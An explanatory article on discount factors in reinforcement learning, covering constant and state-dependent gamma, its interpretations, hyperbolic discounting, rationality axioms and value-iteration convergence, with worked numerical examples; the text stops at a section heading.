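# Discounting in reinforcement learning: constant and state-dependent discount factors, and why deep RL sets gamma below one

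## What does a discount factor do to future rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many actions bring reward only after a delay. For example, a good chess move may decide the game forty moves later. The discount factor, written gamma (γ), is a number between zero and one that sets how much a delayed reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's weight by gamma, so at a gamma of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

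*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces discounting to economics, where Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted utility model in 1937. In reinforcement learning, gamma may express a real feature of the task, such as a preference for early results, but engineers may also tune it to improve learning. Agents that use neural networks usually train with a gamma slightly below one, even when their final score is an undiscounted sum of rewards.

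### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces the basic terms with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The *agent* is the robot's decision-making program, and anything the program cannot change at will is part of its environment. The *state* is the agent's current situation, which in this example is whether the battery is high or low. In each state the agent chooses an *action*. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

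The probability of each next state then depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Such a problem is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the designer must describe the state in a way that meets this condition. If a robot's state is a single camera image, without its velocity, the same action can lead to different outcomes from two identical images, and the condition fails.

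A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. To rank policies one needs a score. That score is the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards one, two and more steps later. With a gamma of 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. A gamma of one gives the plain sum, and a gamma of zero leaves only the immediate reward. Some books, including Sutton and Barto's, number the first reward as step one, so the exponent on gamma is one less than the reward's index, but the sum is the same. For a task that never ends, a gamma below one keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

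Since chance enters into what happens, the useful quantity is an average. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The return from now equals the present reward plus gamma times the return from the next step, and values inherit this recursion. It is the *Bellman equation*:

v(state) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected v(next state)

Some illustrative numbers make this concrete. Let a search bring 2 cans on average and a wait 0.5. Let a search leave the battery level unchanged with probability 0.8. Otherwise a high battery drops to low, and a low one runs flat, whereupon the robot's rescuers collect it and charge it fully. Consider the policy "search when high, recharge when low" at a gamma of 0.9:

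v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

Solving these two equations gives 16.95 for a high battery and 15.25 for a low one. Risking one more search on a low battery and then returning to the policy has an expected return of 15.03, slightly less than 15.25, so recharging is better.

Lowering gamma to 0.5, with the office, battery and cans unchanged, makes the risky search the better choice. Searching is then worth 2.09 and recharging 1.82, because the benefit of a full battery comes later than the cans and is discounted more. The preference switches at a gamma of 5/7, or about 0.714.

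### How fast the weight falls

A reward k steps away has weight γ^k. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This value is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still have much weight. The *half-life* is the delay at which the weight falls to one half, and it equals ln(0.5)/ln(γ).

| Gamma | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight after 100 steps | Longest delay at which 10 later beats 1 now |
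|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 | 229 steps |
| 0.997 | about 333 | about 231 | 0.74 | 766 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 | 2,301 steps |

Rewards lose weight gradually, with no cutoff at the effective horizon. For a gamma near one, a reward exactly at the horizon still has about 37 per cent of its full weight, and about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond it. Gammas are also easy to misjudge by eye, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer. It is therefore often more informative to think about 1 − γ than about gamma itself.

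The last column of the table comes from a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after k steps. Waiting is better when 10γ^k is greater than 1. At a gamma of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.09 after 21 steps and 0.98 after 22, so the limit is 21 steps. At 0.99 the limit is 229. Increasing the delayed reward extends the limit slowly because the weight falls geometrically. At 0.9, a reward of 100 justifies a wait of 43 steps, only about twice as long as a reward of 10. With such a gamma, a distant reward must be very large to affect what the agent does now.

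Discounting can also change which course of action is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), compare three paths. One gives a reward of 2 per step after a delay of two steps, another gives 10 per step after five steps, and the last gives 11 per step after six. At a gamma of 0.9 the three are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the path to 10 per step. At 0.2 it should take the path to 2 per step. The path to 11 per step has the highest long-run average reward, but it has the highest discounted value only when gamma exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. Raising gamma from 0.90 to 0.91 therefore changes which path is best. The survey concludes that the criterion and its parameters need to be chosen carefully in any application.

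These figures are in steps, and a step can be any length. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, a gamma of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. If the same machine made decisions ten times as often, it would need a gamma of about 0.995 to keep the same horizon. A discount factor copied from one task to another therefore covers a similar length of time only if the steps are similar in length.

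### What gamma can stand for

One way to read a discount factor is as a preference for getting rewards sooner. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which a designer gives a maze-running robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, scores it by the undiscounted sum, and sees no improvement. The robot gets the same score whether it escapes after twenty steps or twenty thousand. Discounting gives it a reason to escape sooner. In Murphy's example, with a gamma of 0.99, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps has 0.84. A designer could get a similar effect by giving a small negative reward at every step, so a discount factor isn't needed just to make an agent hurry.

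Gamma can also be interpreted in terms of an interest rate. If money earns interest at rate i per step, one unit of money received a step from now is worth 1/(1 + i) today, so gamma is 1/(1 + i). A gamma of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1 per cent per step, and a gamma of 0.9 to about 11 per cent. This interpretation is literally correct when rewards are sums of money, but it is an analogy for rewards that earn no interest, such as cans or points in a game.

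The most mathematical interpretation of gamma is the probability that the task continues for another step. The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the example of a machine that breaks down with probability p each day. If the machine earns 1 each day it works, its expected earnings tomorrow are 1 − p, which is the discount factor.

If rewards are not discounted but the task ends after every step with probability 1 − γ, a reward k steps away arrives only if the task survives k steps in a row, which has probability γ^k. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the discounted return. *Discounted cost MDPs* constructs such a task by adding a zero-cost state that the process never leaves, and sending the process there with probability 1 − γ at each step. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the average lifetime of such a task in steps.

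Discounting by a constant gamma is equivalent, in expected value, to a risk of the episode ending at each step, provided that risk is constant, known, and unaffected by what the agent does. A robot near a staircase is in more danger than one in the middle of a room, and a single constant cannot express that difference. The risk is also usually imaginary. A simulated game already has its own endings, so a gamma of 0.99 amounts to adding a further 1 per cent chance of ending at every step.

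Constant risk also makes preferences consistent over time. Fedus and colleagues illustrate this with a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but many would wait the extra day if the same sums were offered in 365 and 366 days. A constant gamma rules out this reversal because both choices depend only on whether 1.1γ exceeds 1. An agent with a daily gamma of 0.9 always takes the earlier sum, and one with a gamma of 0.95 always waits for the later one.

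Measured preferences in people and animals fit a *hyperbolic* curve better than an exponential one, with weights of the form 1/(1 + ct) for a delay t and some positive constant c. Such preferences need not be irrational. Fedus and colleagues draw on a 1998 result by Peter Sozou, who showed that hyperbolic weights follow if the risk per unit of time is constant but unknown and one averages over a suitable range of possible values. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that one's estimate of the risk should fall the longer nothing has gone wrong, so preferences may change with time. On this reading, discounting by a constant gamma means acting as though one knew the risk exactly.

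Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret gamma as a mathematical trick to bound an infinite sum, and they give tractability as a main reason why discounted models have received so much attention. That seems to describe much of practice fairly, since people often choose gamma first and interpret it afterwards.

### How agents learn values

The values for the can-collecting robot came from solving equations with known probabilities. A learning agent usually doesn't know those probabilities and has only its experience. It could estimate values by following a policy to the end of each episode, adding up the discounted rewards, and averaging these returns over many episodes. This method, called *Monte Carlo* estimation, needs no model of the environment. However, its estimates vary a great deal because each return is a sum of many random rewards, and the agent can't learn anything until an episode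 ends.

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, updates after a single step. The agent moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and adjusts its estimate V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. The quantity r + γV(s′) is the target, and the whole bracket is the TD error. Because V(s′) is also an estimate, the update moves one estimate towards a target that contains another, which is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping makes learning faster, but an error in V(s′) passes into V(s), scaled by gamma.

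*Q-learning* applies the same idea to choosing actions. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, and its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The agent can learn about the best policy while following a different one, such as exploring at random. A table in Murphy's overview tracks these values for three states in a row, with a reward of 1 at the far end and a gamma of 0.9. After one episode, only the last state has a value for moving forward, which is 1. The middle state gets 0.9 after the second episode, and the first state gets 0.81 after the third. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode and is multiplied by gamma each time.

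*Actor-critic* methods have two components. The critic estimates values, often by TD learning. The actor is a separate policy, which the algorithm shifts towards actions with high estimated values. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tables in all of these methods with neural networks. An update for one state then also changes the estimates for similar states, and the convergence guarantees for tables do not carry over in general.

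### The task's factor and the algorithm's factor

Gamma is a setting of the algorithm, because it appears in each of these learning targets, but it is also part of the goal, because it appears in the return. Texts disagree on whether to include it in the definition of a Markov decision process. Bista lists it as a component, along with the states and rewards, while Zhao (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, leaves it out. Zhao holds that gamma should ideally come from the task, but observes that deep reinforcement learning is generally far more stable with gamma below one than with gamma equal to one, even if the objective includes no discounting.

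Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give the two roles separate names. The *evaluation discount factor* is the part of the problem that helps define how good the final policy is, and the algorithm's designer cannot change it. For a game scored by total points, it is one. The *guidance discount factor* is the one the algorithm uses to compute a policy. The designer may set it lower, but the resulting policy is still judged using the evaluation factor.

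Suppose the office evaluates the can-collecting robot with a discount factor of 0.99. An algorithm that plans with a guidance factor of 0.8 has the robot recharge when its battery is low, which gives an evaluated return of 166.9 from a full battery. Planning with 0.99 gives the same policy and so the same return. Planning with 0.5 makes the robot search on a low battery instead, and the evaluated return falls to 151.2. Lowering the guidance factor from 0.99 to 0.8 shortens the planning horizon from 100 steps to 5 without reducing the return, because the robot's policy changes only at 0.714. A few lines of algebra are enough to find that threshold in this example, but in a task large enough to need a neural network, the designer seldom knows where it is.

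## How does a state-dependent discount factor differ from a constant one?

A *state-dependent discount factor* can change from step to step, so unlike a constant gamma, it can reflect the greater danger a robot faces near a staircase. The simplest form depends only on the agent's current state, while the general form depends on the whole transition, meaning the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches.

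### A product in place of a power

Under a constant factor, a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. Under a variable factor, its weight is the product of the factors on the k transitions in between:

G = r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃r₃ + …

Here γ₁ is the factor on the transition out of the present state, γ₂ the factor on the transition after that, and so on. If all the factors are equal, this is the usual return with a constant discount factor. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the first four rewards have weights 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.405. A single low factor reduces the weight of every reward after it.

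The return still equals the present reward plus γ₁ times the return from the next step, so there is still a Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) v(s′)]

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′. The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and the agent then reaches s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). Unlike a constant factor, this one varies with the next state, so it must stay inside the average over next states. Suppose the next state is equally likely to have a value of 10 and a factor of one, or a value of zero and a factor of zero. The expected discounted value is 5, but multiplying the average factor (0.5) by the average value (5) would wrongly give 2.5.

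Sources differ on which transition a state's factor applies to. Early work in reinforcement learning attached the factor to the state the agent arrives in. The economics paper *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) makes it depend on the current state of an outside process, while the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets it depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a factor of 0.9 for a high battery and 0.5 for a low one, and its battery goes from high to low to high. If the factor belongs to the state the robot leaves, the three rewards have weights 1, 0.9 and 0.45. If it belongs to the state the robot enters, they have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.45. Anyone who copies factors from one paper into another's formula should check which convention each uses. Below, γ(s) means the factor on the transition out of s.

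### Two routes to the same reward

Suppose route A gives a reward of 1 after one transition with a discount factor of 0.5, and route B gives the same reward after two transitions with factors of 0.9 each. Route A is worth 0.5 and route B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent should take the longer route.

No constant discount factor from zero to one gives this preference. With a constant γ, route A is worth γ and route B is worth γ², which is smaller whenever γ is strictly between zero and one. If γ is one, the routes are worth the same, and if γ is zero, both are worth nothing. This is because a constant factor discounts a route only by its number of steps.

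The discount factors in this example could be chances of survival. If the robot falls down the stairs half the time on route A, its chance of arriving is 0.5. If it gets stuck one time in ten at each of two doorways on route B, its chance of arriving by that route is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### The same values with a constant factor

The survival reading gives a way to convert variable factors into a constant one. Let every factor be at most g, where g is below one. Build a new task with the same rewards and the constant factor g. On leaving state s, the process continues as before with probability γ(s)/g. Otherwise, with probability 1 − γ(s)/g, it moves to an absorbing state, which pays nothing and which it never leaves. The agent still collects the reward for its present action in either case. The value of s in the new task is

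v(s) = r(s) + g × [(γ(s)/g) × E v(s′) + (1 − γ(s)/g) × 0] = r(s) + γ(s) × E v(s′)

where r(s) is the expected immediate reward and E v(s′) is the expected value of the next state in the original task. The g cancels, which leaves the Bellman equation of the original task. With bounded rewards and g below one, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the two tasks have the same values.

Both routes start from the same state, so their factors must also depend on the action, and γ(s, a)/g replaces γ(s)/g. With g = 0.9, the process continues along route A with probability 0.5/0.9 and otherwise ends. Route B never ends early. The values are 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as before. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) gives a more general transformation that also rescales the costs in each state. When the scale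 is the same in every state, it reduces to this construction.

Changing the transition probabilities can therefore produce any values that a variable factor below g can. The variable factor is still more convenient for a learner. A program that learns from a real robot can't make the robot vanish 44 per cent of the time, but it can multiply each learning target by a different number. The two methods are also equivalent only on average. Route A returns exactly 0.5 every time with the variable factor, but in the converted task it returns either 0.9 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. A learner would need many samples to average out that noise.

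### Ending an episode with a factor of zero

In *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, White (2016) uses discount factors that depend on the transition to separate the task from the environment. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities. A task adds a set of policies, a reward function, a discount factor γ(s, a, s′) between zero and one, and an interest function that sets how much accuracy matters in each state. Many tasks can then share one environment. For example, one agent may have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room in the same office.

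This separation removes the division between *episodic* tasks, which end and restart, and *continuing* tasks, which do not. In White's example, an agent moves left or right along a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each move gives a reward of −1, and moving right from s₃ completes the task. Textbooks usually send the agent to an absorbing state, and the program then returns it to s₁ for a new episode. White instead treats the move right from s₃ as an ordinary transition to s₁ with a discount factor of zero, while all other transitions have a factor of one. The learning target for the final move is −1 + 0 × V(s₁) = −1, so nothing from the next episode affects the value of this one. The same learning code then works for both kinds of task, and only the sequence of discount factors differs.

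A discount factor that depends only on the arrival state can't do this without an extra state. The table gives the values of three moves for a policy that goes right with probability 0.75, assuming a move left from s₁ keeps the agent in s₁.

| Move | Zero on the transition from s₃ to s₁ (correct) | Zero on every arrival at s₁ | Zero on every arrival at s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from s₂ | −6.04 | −1 | −4.11 |
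| Right from s₂ | −2.93 | −2.54 | −1 |
| Right from s₃ | −1 | −1 | −4.11 |

If the discount is zero on every arrival at s₁, a retreat from s₂ to s₁ counts as the end of the task. Retreating then appears better than going on, so an agent that acted on these values would turn back and never finish. If the discount is zero on every arrival at s₃, the task counts as finished one move too early. Setting it to zero on every departure from s₃ also fails, because the rewards that follow a move left are then ignored too.

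We can fix this by adding a state between s₃ and s₁ solely to apply the zero discount. White proves that adding states always works, but it can require up to one new state for every combination of state, action and next state. For the chain, the general construction increases the number of states from 3 to 21, although one extra state is enough. Each task would also need its own extra states, so tasks could no longer share an environment.

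A discount factor between zero and one on a transition allows what White calls *soft termination*. In one example, a simulated taxi must collect and deliver a passenger. Each step has a penalty of 1, and turns have a slightly larger one, especially with the passenger aboard. A factor of zero at the pickup makes the pickup a separate goal, so the taxi reaches the passenger with as few turns as possible but faces the wrong way afterwards. Its total reward is −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi gives a little weight to later penalties, approaches from a better direction, and has a total reward of −7.7. The gain is small and comes from turning penalties that White added to the standard task, but a designer can use the same method to divide a task into parts without making the agent completely ignore the next part.

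### Predictions and extended actions

A *general value function*, which Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2011, predicts the discounted sum of any signal the agent can observe, not only reward, under a chosen policy and with its own discount factor. The factor helps determine what the function predicts. If the signal is 1 on every step, and the factor is one until the can-collecting robot docks at its charger and zero when it does, the value is the expected number of steps until docking. If the signal is instead the number of cans collected, constant factors of 0.9 and 0.99 give forecasts over roughly ten and a hundred steps.

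White describes a taxi that predicts whether it will hit a wall. The signal is 1 on a collision and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0 on a collision and 1 otherwise. The expected discounted sum of the signal is then the probability that the taxi ever hits a wall. If the discount factor were also 1 on collisions, the sum would count every collision. The discount factor has to depend on the transition because a taxi that drives into a wall stays in the same state, so no state marks the collision. An agent can learn many such predictions from a single stream of experience.

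An *option* is an action that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the hallway". It has its own policy, a set of states where it can start, and a probability β(s′) of stopping when it reaches state s′. White shows that an option is a task with the discount factor 1 − β(s′). The product of these factors over the steps taken is the probability that the option is still running.

Options reduce the number of decisions in a plan, but in the standard framework they don't extend the agent's horizon. If an option takes a hundred steps, the agent still multiplies the value of its outcome by γ^100, which is about 0.006 when gamma is 0.95. In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) therefore use three separate factors. One discounts the rewards received while the option runs, another discounts the option's outcome for each step it took, and the third applies once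 per decision. If the per-step factor on outcomes is one, an option's length doesn't affect the value of where it leads, and the agent discounts that value by the number of decisions. This scheme is a form of state-dependent discounting, since Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to using a per-step factor that is lower where options stop, with suitably modified rewards and stopping probabilities.

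One test of this idea used a grid with a reward of 1 at one goal and 2 at another. With a constant discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent prefers the larger reward only if it is at most 13 steps further away, so in a large enough grid the agent chooses the smaller one. Performance fell as the grid grew when the per-step factor was below one, but stayed the same at every size when the per-step factor was one and a per-decision factor was below one.

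Ignoring duration can also make estimates less noisy. If an option takes 10 or 30 steps with equal probability, a per-step factor of 0.95 multiplies its outcome by 0.60 or 0.21, and the agent has to average over that variation. A factor of one removes it. In a four-room grid with very erratic options, the error from estimated models fell as the factor approached one, as the theory predicts for options that always end in the same place. However, ignoring duration introduces bias, because the agent no longer computes the values of the original step-discounted task. If time matters a lot, the agent will accept options that are too slow. The experiments used small grids and chains, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit in large problems.

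### Which discount factors are rational?

So far the case for variable discount factors has been practical. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks which factors a rational agent could have. The agent ranks *prospects*, each a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. Pitis assumes that these preferences don't depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state, and adds seven axioms.

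| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Asymmetry | An agent that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p. |
| 2. Negative transitivity | An agent that does not prefer p to q, or q to r, does not prefer p to r. |
| 3. Independence | An agent that prefers p to q also prefers a lottery between p and r to the same lottery between q and r. |
| 4. Continuity | If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is better than q, and another is worse. |
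| 5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | If two policies produce the same process from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there. |
| 6. Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks plans for the time after an action in the same order before and after it takes the action. |
| 7. Horizon continuity | Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching as n grows. |

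The first four are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which an agent maximises the expected value of some utility U. From the full set, Pitis derives the recursion

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E U(s′, Π)

where Π is the policy the agent follows after action a, R is a reward and Γ is a positive discount factor that depends on the state and the action.

For a given state and action, the agent has one utility function over plans for what it does afterwards just before acting, and another just after. Dynamic consistency requires the two functions to rank all plans, including randomised ones, in the same order. Two expected-utility functions that do so can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. The scale factor is the discount factor Γ(s, a), and the constant is the reward R(s, a). The argument doesn't tie Γ for one state and action to Γ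 for another, so the discount factor need not be constant.

The result does not need every axiom. The proof never uses horizon continuity, which rules out factors that let the distant future dominate. The fifth axiom is also unnecessary if a prospect is defined as the process that a policy generates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses this definition and derives the same recursion from expected utility and dynamic consistency alone. Dynamic consistency is needed because it connects the utility before an action to the utility after it, and without that connection there is no discount factor. The first four axioms, which give expected utility, guarantee that this connection is linear.

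*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) derives a similar result from preferences over finite histories. Its additional axiom requires that placing a transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Although this axiom already contains the discount factor, the paper shows that, if factors may exceed one, it is equivalent to the simpler requirement that a shared first transition never changes the preference order of the histories that follow. The equivalence holds only for positive factors, because a factor of zero makes the agent indifferent between histories it would otherwise rank. The simpler requirement is close to dynamic consistency, so both derivations get the discount factor from similar assumptions.

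Pitis gives an example of preferences that no constant discount factor fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and it can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying high forever has a utility of 50, staying in the middle 0, and staying low 100. Going straight down to the low path is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle. If the agent first takes one more step at its own level, going down is worth 60 from the high path and 70 from the middle. To match these last four utilities under a constant gamma, the reward must be 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path and 70 − 80γ for one along the middle. Staying in the middle forever is then worth 10 more than staying high, at every gamma below one, when it should be worth 50 less. Discount factors of 0.5 for steps along the high path, 0.875 for steps along the middle and 0.9 for all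 other moves reproduce all the utilities.

Yet a constant factor is enough for an agent that acts optimally. Pitis proves that for any gamma in [0, 1), a unique "optimizing MDP" has the same optimal policy and optimal values. Its reward is R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E U*(s′), where U* is the utility of acting optimally from that point on. In the two-route example with a constant gamma of 0.9, this gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for setting out on route A and zero for route B. Route A is then worth −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 and route B 0.81, matching their original values.

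This substitute has two weaknesses. The designer must already have solved the problem, because calculating the rewards requires the optimal utilities. If both routes led to a reward of 10, for example, the penalty on route A would have to be 4, even though the factors of 0.5 and 0.9 would not change. The substitute can also rank suboptimal policies wrongly. In the cliff example with a gamma of 0.9, staying high scores −30 and staying in the middle scores −20, although their true utilities are 50 and 0. Pitis relates the error to how far a policy falls short of the optimum, but shows that a better score in the substitute doesn't guarantee a better true utility. This is a serious limitation in large tasks, where an agent may never find the optimal policy.

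Pitis presents the axioms as support for a slight generalisation of White's formalism in which Γ may exceed one. Suppose the cliff walker trips half the time and slides from the high path to the middle, where the best policy is worth 80. If the factor for a high step is 1.2, the utility of trying to stay high satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The utility is finite because the factor times the chance of staying high is 0.6, which is below one. Factors above one also occur in economics. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* discusses a model whose factor averages 0.99875 but often exceeds one because of large random shocks.

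In another respect the axioms are stricter than White's formalism, because they give a factor that is always positive and doesn't depend on the next state. In White's chain, an agent about to finish an episode is indifferent to what it will do in the next one, but once it is back at s₁ it cares, which violates dynamic consistency. A factor that varies with the next state causes a similar conflict, because before acting the agent weights the next states by factors that it ignores afterwards. Pitis avoids the problem by using a separate terminal state for episodic tasks. White's zero factor is best understood as shorthand for such a state.

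### Discounting by elapsed time

A discount factor that belongs to a transition stays the same as time passes. Once the agent has completed part of a plan, the factors for the completed transitions drop out of the weights of all the remaining rewards, so the ranking of the remaining options doesn't change. Under hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + ct), the ranking can change if the agent keeps measuring t from the current moment.

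Let c be 1 per day, and let the agent choose between 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 7. On day 0 these are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/8 = 1.88, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On day 2 both are worth 2.5. On day 5 the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 15/3 = 5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new. The economist Robert Strotz first showed that discount rates that vary with delay can make plans inconsistent in this way, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts. David Laibson's later *quasi-hyperbolic* form has the same effect. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, where a β below one further discounts every delayed reward.

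The reversal occurs because the agent starts again from the factor 1/2 every morning, not because of the shape of the curve. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are products of the daily factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If those factors belong to fixed dates, the agent on day 5 applies 6/7 and then 7/8 to the later reward, values it at 15 × 6/8 = 11.25, and keeps to its plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) cites a general result by Lattimore and Hutter from 2014 that an agent's plans remain consistent exactly when its relative preferences between future rewards stay the same throughout its life. Factors that vary by date meet this condition, and they can be treated as state-dependent if the state includes the date. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets factors vary with both the date and the transition, and proves that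 an optimal policy then needs only the current state and date.

This also clarifies how hyperbolic discounting can be a response to a constant but unknown risk. In the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution (a standard distribution over positive numbers, unrelated to the discount factor). In the simplest case, the chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + ct). If an agent survives five days and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, it gets the factors 6/7 and 7/8 from the dated version, so it sticks to its plans. Reversing a plan needs a different explanation, such as a failure to update or a real preference for the present. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) also derives hyperbolic discounting from the structure of rewards and hazards, without assuming it as a fixed preference.

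An agent can reverse its plans even when every discount factor is constant. In an example from Pitis's 2023 paper, an agent chooses each day between work, which gives a reward of 0.3 discounted with a gamma of 0.9, and play, which gives 0.5 discounted with a gamma of 0.5. It values a plan by adding the two discounted totals. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing forever 1.00, playing for one day and then working 3.20, and playing for two days and then working 3.18. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the four values are the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, the worst of the four options.

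Pitis proves that no general rule for combining objectives with different discount factors can avoid this while keeping expected utility, dynamic consistency and a mild condition that the agent is indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. The agent can avoid it if its state also records how far each objective's weight has fallen. On the second day, play then keeps its weight of 0.5 from the original plan, and work keeps its weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68 and starting work is worth 2.70, so the agent works.

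## When is an infinite discounted sum finite?

An agent can rank policies by value only if the values are finite. If rewards are bounded, a constant discount factor below one keeps the values finite. With a factor of one, whether they are finite depends on whether the task is sure to end. With a variable factor, which may sometimes exceed one, it depends on the product of the factors along the agent's path.

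### The bound for a constant factor

Suppose that no reward is larger than Rmax in absolute value. The return is then at most Rmax × (1 + γ + γ² + …) in absolute value. To add up this series, let S be the sum of its first n terms. Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along, so almost everything cancels when we subtract γS from S:

S − γS = 1 − γⁿ, and therefore S = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

When gamma is below one, γⁿ goes to zero as n grows, which leaves

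|G| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ)

The can-collecting robot expects at most 2 cans per step, so at a gamma of 0.9 no policy can be worth more than 20. The best policy is worth 16.95 when the robot starts with a full battery. By the same argument, the rewards from step n onwards are worth at most γⁿRmax/(1 − γ), which limits what an agent loses by ignoring them. With a gamma of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, all the rewards after the first thousand steps are together worth less than 0.005.

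### Why repeated updates converge

The Bellman operator, T, turns one table of values into another. In each state it takes the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

The optimal values are a table that T leaves unchanged. *Value iteration* searches for that table by starting from any values and applying T repeatedly. One application of T to all the states is called a sweep.

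To see why this works, take two tables v and w, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations and cancels. What remains is γ times the average gap over the next states, and an average of gaps can't exceed the largest one, so the two results differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this limit, because if no number in a list moves by more than γd, the largest number doesn't either. Hence

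max |Tv − Tw| ≤ γ max |v − w|

So T is a contraction with ratio γ. It can't have two fixed points, since it would have to shrink the gap between them while leaving both in place. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists and that value iteration converges to it from any starting table. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error a thousandfold takes at most ln(1000)/ln(1/γ) sweeps, rounded up.

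| Gamma | Sweeps to cut the error a thousandfold | Sweeps from zero to an error of 0.01, if every reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 11,508 |

The last column grows faster because the values grow with gamma, so an initial table of zeros is further from the correct values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general count as log(‖V‖/ε)/log(1/γ), where ‖V‖ is the largest value and ε is the acceptable error. A high gamma also magnifies mistakes in the rewards. If every reward is too high by 0.1, the values are too high by 1 at a gamma of 0.9 and by 100 at 0.999.

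### When convergence is faster than gamma

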